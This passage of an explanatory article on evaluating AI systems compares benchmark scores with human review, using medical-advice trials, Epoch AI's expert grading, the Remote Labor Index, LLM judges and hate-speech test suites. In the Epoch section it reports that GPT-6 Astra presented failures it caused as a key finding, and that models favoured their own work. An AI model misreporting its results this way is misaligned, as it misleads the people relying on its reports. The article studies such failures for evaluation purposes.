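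The participants were not ill. They were paid £2.25 to imagine symptoms they had read about. Someone in real pain might describe it more fully, or might panic and describe it worse.

The percentages are also a poor guide to what would happen today. The researchers collected their data between August and October 2024, and developers had replaced all three models with stronger ones by the time the article appeared in February 2026. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but did not know whether users would benefit. A current model might well ask better questions, which would address the first loss. The second loss occurred after the model had already mentioned the right condition, so more medical knowledge would not necessarily reduce it.

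### Exam questions and simulated patients

Bean and colleagues checked whether two tests that take less work would have predicted the results of their 1,298-person trial. For the first, they gave the models 236 questions about the same medical conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models usually scored above 60%, roughly the pass mark for people. In several cases, a model scored more than 80% on the questions that matched a scenario, but fewer than 20% of the participants using that model answered the scenario correctly.

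The researchers then replaced the participants with a language model. GPT-4o played a patient with no medical knowledge, consulted one of the three models and answered the same two questions. Across 300 conversations, these simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did. They also behaved much more uniformly. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the best course of action or none did.

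The simulation also did not reliably identify the scenarios that people found hard. Simulated scores were only weakly related to real ones for the course of action, and unrelated for medical conditions. A developer who used these simulated patients to decide which conditions needed attention would have done no better than guessing. The same caution applies to a social media company that wants to save money by having a language model play its moderators. GPT-4o is also an old model, and a newer one might play a more realistic patient, but a developer would need results from real people to find out.

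### What people raise without being asked

Bean and colleagues decided in advance what to record about each conversation, apart from their notes on unusual ones. In other studies, more of what gets examined depends on the material or the participants, and these studies can uncover problems that the researchers had not thought to measure.

An early example is BT45, a program that long predates today's language models and wrote short summaries of patient records to help clinicians decide on treatment. An evaluation found it less effective than hoped but did not show why. In 2008, its developers examined the cases where it had done badly. According to Reiter, who took part, they found problems with the summaries as narratives, including a poor overview of how the patient's condition had changed over a longer period. A checker who compares each sentence with the record could easily miss this,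 because every sentence can be true even if the summary doesn't make clear whether the patient is getting better or worse.

Reiter describes a similar finding about GPT-4 from Mengxuan Sun's focus groups. In sessions of about an hour, participants read GPT-4's summaries of patient data on their own and then discussed them. Besides distrusting GPT-4, they criticised the amount of medical jargon and the lack of personalisation to a patient's circumstances. A lack of personalisation is hard to find in a rating and annotation task like Sun's, because no phrase in the summary is wrong. A general statement about a treatment may be accurate but ignore that the patient lives alone, which only she can point out.

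Factual errors may also matter more to patients than an annotation shows. Reiter notes that patients doubted GPT-4 especially after seeing the mistakes in the examples. An annotator would record a wrong laboratory result as one error, but a patient who notices it may stop believing the rest of the summary. Discussions among patients, clinicians and computer scientists led to further insights.

A questionnaire can also reveal issues its designers did not expect if it invites comments. Adarsa Sivaprasad, another of Reiter's students, asked patients about a tool that predicts the chance of success in fertility treatment, and their free-text comments raised issues that the structured questions had not covered. Similarly, when the developers asked Pregnancy Justice's staff about irrelevant articles, they learned that the staff wanted some of them.

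People's opinions of a system are still weak evidence of how well it works for them. In the medical trial, participants who used GPT-4o were worse than the control group at naming relevant conditions, but about as confident in their answers. In a survey afterwards, they were also more willing than the control group to recommend language models to friends and family for medical purposes. If Bean and colleagues had relied on interviews, they might have concluded that GPT-4o was helping.

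Sun's patients had the opposite attitude, but patients who say in a discussion that they would struggle to trust GPT-4 may still follow its advice at home. In a focus group, one person's vivid complaint can also influence what everyone else says. Three groups cannot show what share of patients would refuse to use the summaries.

### Expert review at Epoch AI

Many models now produce finished work, such as a research report or a chart, and judging it takes someone who knows what good work looks like. In October 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, gave six models 11 of its own staff's tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Reviewers graded the results by the standards they would apply to an employee (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, in *We tried to automate Epoch*). Each task had a rubric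 listing what good work should include or achieve, and the score was the percentage of items that the model's work satisfied.

Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models a month later, and Hong (2026) published the results in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Epoch also runs an index that combines scores from many benchmarks, so it is possible to compare the two kinds of result:

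| Date | Models | Benchmark index | Average under hand grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2026 | GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra ahead | 65% each |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 | Roughly tied | 65% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 82% for Claude Fable 5.2 |

In October, the models differed on the index but not under hand grading. In November, they tied on the index but were 17 points apart under hand grading. Both times, the index would have misled someone choosing a model for this kind of work.

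The 17-point gap is less precise than it looks, because each of the 11 equally weighted tasks is worth about nine points of the average. A model that did very badly on two of them could fall that far behind. The reviewers also applied one organisation's standards, and a company with different tastes in charts or research might grade the same work differently.

None of the six models in the November round met the standard for an employee on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. The reviewers found that on research tasks the models recycled existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and struggled to identify the most important results. The models also preferred their own work to better work by people, which is another reason not to let a model grade itself.

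### A grade and the reasons for it

Hand grading by experts still produces numbers, as a rating scale does. Epoch's 65% is an aggregate metric, and the qualitative evidence is the reviewers' written comments on the work.

In the October round, GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other language models. It set their output length limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. In a rubric with 20 equal items, a report might lose one or two items for a mistake like this, about as much as for an unlabelled chart and a missing reference. A reader who knew only the score would not learn that the report's main conclusion was false.

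Hong and colleagues warn that models may earn their points on the easier items. For example, models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. A score of 65% therefore does not mean that 65% of the work is done. The models' work on every task would have been rejected or sent back for revision if an employee had submitted it, and someone still has to find and fix each mistake.

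Some faults would be hard to put into a rubric. Epoch gave Fable 5.1 many examples of its house style and asked for a graphic. The model produced a chart with too much information to communicate anything clearly, while Epoch's own designer produced a simple one. Each extra label in the model's chart might have been correct and even useful by itself.

The score also depends on which tasks remain in the set. Epoch removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and staff now partly automate that step. Removing the task is sensible if the purpose is to study what models still cannot do, but the average then understates how much of Epoch's work could be automated.

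### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, product design and data analysis. For each project, an agent receives the client's brief and files, and reviewers compare its work with what a paid professional delivered. The researchers tried using rubrics but gave them up. They found that an agent's work could satisfy every item in a rubric and still fall below professional standards, particularly in design.

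Reviewers therefore make an overall judgement of whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as what they commissioned. They rate it as worse than the professional's and unacceptable, as good and acceptable, or better, and explain their rating in writing. Three reviewers judge each project independently, and the majority decides. The automation rate is the percentage of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent in the original study, Manus, achieved 2.5%.

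The reviewers agreed 94.4% of the time, but high agreement is easy when nearly all the work is bad. Two people who each accepted a random 4% of projects would agree 92% of the time. When reviewers compared two agents' work, where answers are more evenly spread, they agreed 56.9% of the time, against 33% for random choices. The researchers also audited every project that reviewers had marked as successful, which matters more here because a few wrong acceptances would greatly inflate a rate of 2.5%.

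A score of 2.5% leaves 97.5% of the projects unexplained. To find out what had gone wrong, Mazeika and colleagues grouped the reviewers' written justifications from roughly 400 evaluations:

| Problem | Share of agents' work affected | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% | Childlike drawings made of simple shapes |
| Incomplete work | 35.7% | A video of 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes |
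| Corrupted or unusable files | 17.6% | An empty file |
| Inconsistencies | 14.8% | A house that looks different from each angle |

The shares add up to more than 100% because a piece of work with several problems is counted in several categories, which avoids the distortion that Beesetty found with single labels. The problems also need different fixes. A simple program could check for empty files and short videos before an agent submits its work, but that check would not improve a childlike drawing. "Poor quality" is the most common category and the least informative, because it covers everything from robotic voice-overs to ugly game graphics, so a developer would have to return to the justifications to learn what to change. The 94.4% agreement figure applies to the reviewers' verdicts, not to these categories.

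These failures also come from 2025 agents. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported a top automation rate of 15.8%, for Claude Fable 5. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. With a success rate that high, the shares in the table have almost certainly changed, and finding out how would require a new reading of reviewers' justifications.

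### Faults that appear on closer inspection

The examples published with the July results suggest that the remaining faults are becoming harder to see. In one project, a client wanted an engagement ring redesigned around a stone of a different shape, with a 3D model and realistic pictures. The reviewers thought Fable 5's ring was much better than earlier AI attempts. On closer examination, they still found it unprofessional because its prongs were crude and rounded.

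Another client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture, but made it with an image generator. The 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was malformed and had no surface textures. Someone who looked only at the picture could have accepted it. As with the medical advice, the problem would have appeared only in use, when the client opened the 3D file to change something.

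An LLM judge has the same difficulty. Center for AI Safety built one that was meant to open the files in the right software and inspect them as a client would. The developers adjusted its threshold so that its overall acceptance rate on four earlier models matched the human rate of 3.3%. They then tried it on two newer models:

| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
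| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

These rates mean that, of GPT-5.5's 240 projects, people accepted 15 and the judge accepted 43. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could help developers track relative progress. Its developers attribute the inflated rates to its limited skill with professional software, which also limits the agents it judges. The judge had matched people well on crude work but became unreliable when the work looked better, and its developers found this out only because people had also graded the new work.

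Human reviewers may also find the task harder as models improve. They were asked to spend at most 20 minutes on each original verdict and took 11.4 minutes on average, which is long enough to notice an empty file or an eight-second video. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as agents' work became more complex, and suggested using more experienced reviewers and allowing them more time.

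## How should the two kinds of evidence be combined, and what does it cost?

In a mixed-methods evaluation, researchers plan the quantitative and qualitative parts so that each informs the other. Lorenzini, Osorio-Galeano and colleagues (2024), in *Practical Guide to Achieve Rigor and Data Integration in Mixed Methods Research*, describe three basic designs:

| Design | Order of work | Question it answers | Example for classifier A |
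|---|---|---|---|
| Explanatory sequential | Scores, then cases chosen to explain them | Why is the score what it is? | Analysts read the 50 wrongful flags to see what they have in common |
| Exploratory sequential | Open exploration, then a metric for what it found | What should we measure, and how common is it? | Moderators describe A's worst habits, and the company builds a test for them |
| Convergent | Both at once, analysed separately and then compared | Do the scores and people's experience point the same way? | The company scores A for a month while a researcher interviews moderators |

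### Scores first

The explanatory design suits a team with a puzzling score. *Cross-Lingual Response Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) compares Claude's answers in six languages. Automatic metrics showed that Claude's creative writing in Romanian had little surface similarity to its writing in the other languages. Expert readers attributed the difference to a distinct literary tradition rather than to task drift or bad translation. Bean and colleagues worked in the same order, reading 30 conversations to explain the results of their medical trial.

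The weakness of this design is that people look for explanations only where a number seems odd. Classifiers A and C have identical confusion matrices, so no one would have reason from those scores to examine how C treats one group's dialect.

### Exploration first

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) used the exploratory design to build the *HateCheck* test suite. They interviewed 21 people at 16 British, German and American organisations that deal with online hate. Most had been targets of it themselves. The interviews began with open questions about online hate, such as the biggest challenges in tackling it, and then turned to detection models and what moderation systems get wrong. One person complained that the system flags the quotation when people quote someone to call them out, which is also classifier A's main fault.

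From the interviews and earlier research, the team listed 59 things a hate-speech detector should be able to do. They kept 29 and wrote short test cases for each. These are the results of four detectors on two of the 29 tests:

| Detector | Explicit hatred correctly flagged | Quotations that denounce hate correctly left alone |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained on one dataset | 88.6% | 26.6% |
| BERT, trained on another dataset | 90.7% | 32.9% |
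| Perspective (Google Jigsaw) | 98.6% | 15.6% |
| SiftNinja (Two Hat) | 7.9% | 79.8% |

BERT is an early language model that researchers can train to classify text. The interviewee's complaint held for three of the four detectors. The fourth, SiftNinja, seems to be an exception only because it hardly flagged anything, as the other column shows.

A fixed test also lets researchers compare models over time. In 2026, Wang and Song judged MiniMax M3.1 Flash inadequate on these quotations, though it still got 84% of them right. The BERT models misclassified more content about women than about some other groups, and Wang and Song found a similar gap in two current models.

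A metric leaves out some of what exploratory work uncovers. Röttger and colleagues left out humour because neither their interviewees nor earlier researchers agreed on when a joke is hateful. They also left out anything that requires the context of a conversation. A detector could therefore pass all 29 of their tests and still handle hateful jokes badly.

The exploration may also need to be repeated for other regions. *SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) adapted the suite for Southeast Asia with the help of local experts. It made people living with HIV a protected category for the Philippines and Vietnam, but not for Indonesia or Thailand. Three native speakers then checked each of 16,415 test cases in four languages, and 13,579 cases remained. At ten seconds each, those roughly 49,000 judgements would take about 137 hours.

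### Both at once

In the convergent design, researchers finish each analysis before comparing them, so that neither result influences the other. The comparison can change a decision. *Evaluating LLMs in Experiential Context* (Dierk, Healey and Dogan, 2025) describes a study of CoQuest, a tool that helps people think up research questions. One version made users feel more creative, but another produced questions that users rated as more creative. The study compared two sets of ratings, not numbers with interviews, but a team that had collected only one set could have chosen the wrong version for its purpose.

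### Triangulation

Triangulation means studying a question with more than one method, so that one method's weaknesses are less likely to determine the answer. Lorenzini and colleagues advise against using the word in mixed-methods research and prefer "integration", which also covers using one result to plan the next step.

A report that gives A's F1 and prints three remarks from moderators beside it has not triangulated anything. The remarks may concern a different question, and the writer may have left out the moderators who disagreed. Triangulation requires researchers to compare the findings point by point. In a study of air filters in care homes, *Implementation and acceptability of high efficiency particulate air filters*, researchers analysed the two kinds of data separately and then put the main findings in a shared table, known as a joint display. They judged whether each pair showed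 agreement, partial agreement, dissonance (a conflict) or silence (evidence from one side only). A joint display for classifier A might look like this:

| Topic | Scores and counts | Interviews | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quoted abuse | 30 of 50 wrongful flags | Moderators call it A's most common mistake | Agreement |
| Correct flags that moderators dismiss | 40 of 150 | Some say A's confidence feels like criticism | Partial agreement: a count and a possible reason |
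| Quality of flags | Precision of 0.75 | Moderators say nearly every flag is wrong | Dissonance |
| Effect on people who report attacks on themselves | No data | Users say they stopped posting | Silence |

The silent row may be the most useful, because it shows the company what it has not measured. Agreement between the two kinds of evidence counts for less when they share a source. If the same moderators labelled the test set and gave the interviews, the two would probably agree because both reflect the same people's judgments.

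Researchers can also disagree about the verdicts. The procedure in *Electronic screen technology use and connection to nature in Canadian adolescents* includes recording those disagreements and showing the results to the people concerned. For the company, that would mean showing the table to its moderators.

### When the findings conflict

When numbers and interviews conflict, neither the wider coverage of the numbers nor the vividness of the interviews is enough reason to trust one over the other. Moffatt, White and colleagues (2006) show a better way to handle such a conflict in *Using quantitative and qualitative data in health services research*. Their pilot trial offered advice on welfare benefits to 126 people over 60 in Newcastle, some immediately and others after six months. Questionnaires showed almost no effect on health or social life. But when the researchers interviewed 25 of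 the participants, the 14 who had gained money described wide-ranging improvements, such as better food, easier transport and less worry about money.

The researchers looked for reasons on both sides:

- The trial was too small to detect modest effects. At the first follow-up after their assessment, 14% of those entitled to money had not yet received any, and the others had received it for only two months on average.
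- The interviewees were slightly older than the full sample and more of them had long-term illnesses, but the differences seemed too small to explain the conflict.
- More data, collected at 24 months, confirmed both original findings.
- The questionnaires did not cover some of the benefits that interviewees valued, such as managing independently at home. On physical health, there was no conflict. The scores did not improve, and the interviewees had not expected their health to.

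Moffatt and colleagues concluded that the conflict arose largely because the questionnaires and interviews covered different outcomes. This is plausible, but goodwill may also have made the interviewees' accounts more favourable, since all of them viewed the service positively, including those who gained no money from it. *The clinical and cost effectiveness of a Breathlessness Intervention Service* reports another trial in which the interviews were more favourable than the measurements.

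Suppose A's precision on the test set is 0.75, but moderators say that nearly every flag is wrong. The company should check four things before it prefers either finding:

1. The reference labels. If annotators labelled quoted abuse as hateful, A's flags on such posts would count as correct in the test but look wrong to moderators. People who can't see A's decisions should relabel a sample.
2. The sample. A fifth of the test posts are hateful. If the share on the live platform is 1%, only about 11% of A's flags there would be right. The test score and the complaint would both be accurate.
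3. The construct. Precision measures agreement with the labels, while a moderator may call a flag "wrong" because the post is too trivial to act on. Similarly, *Mi:dm 2.0 Korea-centric Bilingual Language Models* (2026) notes that a model with a higher benchmark score can get lower ratings from people because it mixes languages or writes incoherent sentences.
4. The population. The moderators may handle only appeals, where mistakes are common, or the annotators may not belong to the groups that hateful posts attack.

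Some conflicts will remain after these checks. *Discrepancies between qualitative and quantitative evaluation of randomised controlled trial results* argues that such conflicts can lead to new findings and do not mean the study failed. The company should report both results and base each decision on the evidence relevant to it. The live precision matters most for deciding how many moderators to hire, and the interviews matter most for deciding how to display A's confidence.

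### What researchers do now

Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *SPHERE*, reviewed 39 papers from 2022 to 2024, each of which presented a system that people use with a language model. The two fields had different gaps:

| Practice | Papers |
|---|---|
| NLP papers that tested performance in real-world scenarios | 10 of 18 |
| HCI papers that did so | 20 of 21 |
| NLP papers with user evaluations that recruited experts in the subject | 3 of 13 |
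| NLP papers with qualitative results that did not justify their choice of examples | 7 |
| Papers from both fields with more than 30 participants | 5 of 39 |

Most of these tests were controlled experiments with set tasks, so "real-world scenarios" overstates how realistic they were. Only two of the 39 papers studied a system in everyday use. Among the seven NLP papers, four presented case studies and three printed selected examples. Readers could not tell whether these were typical or the most striking.

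Interviewing twelve people may be enough to uncover a problem, but a statistical comparison of two systems usually needs more. Ma and colleagues' own counts also depend on judgement. Before dividing up the papers, six of them independently coded only two in common, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.69.

Dierk and colleagues found the opposite gap in HCI. They analysed 23 papers from the 2023 and 2024 CHI conferences with "LLM" or "language model" in the title. Twenty evaluated users' experience, but only four measured the model's outputs quantitatively. The usual share is probably even lower, since the researchers had searched for papers that mentioned automatic metrics.

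Dierk and colleagues found that 13 of the 23 papers combined approaches, meaning that they evaluated at least two of three things: the model's outputs, things people made with its help, and people's experience. A study could do this using only rating scales, so the 13 were not necessarily all mixed-methods studies. The survey is unfinished, with 49 papers in the original collection still to analyse.

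### Six ways to ask people

The choice of method can affect the result even when people judge the same texts. Popp, Keck and colleagues (2025) tested this with four quantitative and two qualitative methods in *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, a preprint hosted by the German research organisation Fraunhofer. Four language models answered a question about a page from Fraunhofer's internal website. The researchers chose the best and worst of each model's 20 answers, which gave eight texts.

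Twenty people judged the texts for honesty and comprehensibility. Each used one of the four quantitative methods, so there were five people per method. Everyone could also write comments, and the researchers interviewed them all afterwards. This table shows the estimated cost of a full-sized study comparing the four models:

| Method | What each person does | Minutes per person | People needed | Payments to participants |
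|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct quality estimation | Rates each text from 1 to 5 | 26 | 32 | €169 |
| Best-worst scaling | Picks the best and worst of four texts | 38 | 285 | €2,179 |
| Agreement with a criterion | Says whether each text meets a criterion | 33 | 382 | €2,492 |
| AB testing | Chooses between two texts, for all 28 pairs | 61 | 299 | €3,673 |

AB testing costs almost 22 times as much as direct rating, but takes only 2.3 times as long per person. The rest of the difference comes from the estimated number of people each method needs, which Popp and colleagues calculated from effect sizes. If those effect sizes came from their own five people per method, a different five could have produced quite different totals.

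GPT-4 came first overall with every method, and Mistral came last. Luminous came second in AB testing but third with the other methods, swapping places with Llama 2. Each group consisted of different people, so this change may reflect the people as much as the method. GPT-4 won partly because of how the researchers averaged the texts. Other models' best answers often beat its best, but its worst answer was better than theirs. A user who can generate several answers and choose one might prefer another model.

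The interviews revealed a problem with the ratings. Nine of the 20 participants found it hard to judge whether a text was "honest", partly because they would have needed to know its author's intentions. Many were also unsure whether to judge how well a text reproduced the web page or how well it answered the question. The scores from all four quantitative methods would have hidden these doubts.

Participants seldom wrote comments unless a supervisor reminded them, and gave more insight when they spoke. Popp and colleagues therefore recommend combining direct rating with supervised spoken feedback. Their €169 covers only payments for the rating task, at €12 an hour. Supervising 32 people one at a time would take another 14 hours, not counting any interviews, transcription or coding.

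Some participants had trouble because the screen layout forced them to keep scrolling back to the text. *Lessons from a User Experience Evaluation of NLP Interfaces* (Calò, Penkert and Mahamood, 2025) calls interface design an overlooked factor in whether human evaluations are repeatable. A short trial with two or three people could reveal such problems cheaply.

### Trade-offs and remedies

A team with a limited budget has to give something up whichever methods it chooses:

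| Trade-off | Remedy | Limit of the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Depth against coverage: close reading takes minutes per case, while a metric covers every case | Read a random sample closely, then let a model label the rest and audit its labels | A small sample can miss rare failures, and the audit takes time too |
| Discovery against comparison: open reading finds new problems, but comparison needs fixed categories | Explore first, then fix the codebook and count on new cases | A fixed codebook cannot capture problems that appear later |
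| Expert time: the best readers are costly and busy | Have experts write the codebook and settle hard cases while trained coders do the rest | Coders may not recognise a case that needs an expert |
| Repeatability: anyone can recalculate F1, but nobody can repeat an interview exactly | Publish the sampling rule, codebook, interview guide and model version | Another analyst may still interpret the material differently, and the model may no longer be available |
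| Privacy of transcripts: readers need evidence, but participants need protection | Ask for consent, remove identifying details and publish short extracts | Readers cannot check what the researchers withhold |
| Cherry-picking: a striking example can mislead | Fix a rule for choosing examples before reading, and include cases that do not fit | Even a fairly chosen example does not show how common a problem is |

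Röttger and colleagues published their test cases and annotations but not the interview transcripts, because the work is sensitive and they had promised confidentiality. Readers can therefore check how a detector performs on each test, but not whether the team overlooked something in the interviews.

Reading hateful posts can also harm people's mental well-being, and an evaluation that requires it adds to the reading moderators already do. *HateBuffer* (2025), which looks at protecting moderators by modifying the hate speech they read, cites a 2024 report by the platform X. Only 0.25% of the posts flagged there for hate speech were handled automatically, so people had to review almost all the others.

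### A 40-hour plan for classifier A

Suppose the social media company has to decide whether to keep A and what to repair first. It has 40 hours of paid time, including the time of the people it interviews:

| Step | Who | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Write down the decision, the sampling rules and the expected errors; calculate the scores | Researcher | 2 |
| 2. Read 150 posts from the test set | Two moderators | 10 |
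| 3. Hold and analyse six interviews | Researcher and six participants | 12 |
| 4. Compare the findings and write a codebook | Researcher and both moderators | 4 |
| 5. Label 240 new posts | Both moderators | 8 |
| 6. Settle disagreements and write the report | Researcher and both moderators | 4 |

The 150 posts include all 100 of A's errors, plus 25 true positives and 25 true negatives chosen at random. Someone shuffles them, and each moderator labels every post before seeing its reference label and A's decision, then notes what went wrong, if anything. At two minutes per post, this takes each moderator five hours. The 50 posts where A matched the reference label can reveal errors that A shares with the annotators, but 25 of each kind give only a rough estimate of how common those errors are. If one of the 25 true positives had a wrong label, the 95% confidence interval for the share of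 wrong labels among all true positives would run from about 1% to 20%.

The researcher interviews two other moderators, two users who won appeals after the company removed their posts, and two people from groups that hateful posts often attack. Each interview lasts half an hour and takes another hour to analyse. The researcher finishes this analysis before seeing the moderators' notes. Six interviews are too few to show how common an experience is, but they can reveal harms that the test set does not record.

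Suppose both the notes and the interviews point to posts that quote abuse to condemn it. The 30 errors of this kind do not show how often A gets such posts wrong, so the company needs a new metric. It draws 240 recent posts at random from all those that contain a word on its list of slurs, whether or not A flagged them. Both moderators label each post without seeing A's decision. The results might be:

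| Type of post | Posts | Flagged by A | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes abuse to condemn it | 100 | 60 | 60% wrongly flagged | 50–69% |
| Uses a slur to attack a group | 80 | 64 | 80% correctly flagged | 70–87% |
| Other | 60 | Not part of the metric | | |

The company should report the two rates together. Otherwise, a new version could seem to solve the quotation problem by flagging very little, as SiftNinja did. A good repair would lower the 60% substantially while keeping the 80% about the same. The company needs new posts to measure the repair, since its developers will have studied the current ones.

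Each moderator spends nine hours reading posts, many of them hateful, so the company should spread the work over several days and let moderators stop when they need to.

Ma and colleagues propose an evaluation card with five questions, which can serve as a checklist for what the company discloses:

- What did it evaluate? The report gives the version of A, its instructions and settings, and the share of hateful posts in the test set and on the platform.
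- How? It includes the sampling rules, the codebook and the rule for choosing examples. It also points out that a search for slurs misses people who quote abuse containing none.
- Who took part? It describes the annotators, moderators and interviewees, how the company recruited them, and which affected groups it did not reach.
- When? It gives the dates of the posts and interviews, since both A and the way people use slurs can change.
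- How did it check the results? It reports the moderators' agreement on each category, the reference labels they disputed, and any conflict between the scores and interviews that remains unexplained.

In a small trial of the card, a doctoral student planned how to reproduce a study from another field. The student noticed the study's automatic evaluation and case study only after receiving the card. Ma and colleagues warn that researchers may fill in the card as a formality.

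The company should also disclose what it has withheld. It may need to paraphrase users' posts, because anyone could search for the exact words and find the person who wrote them. A paraphrase can make a borderline post look more clear-cut than it was, so an outside reviewer bound by confidentiality should check a sample of the paraphrases against the originals.
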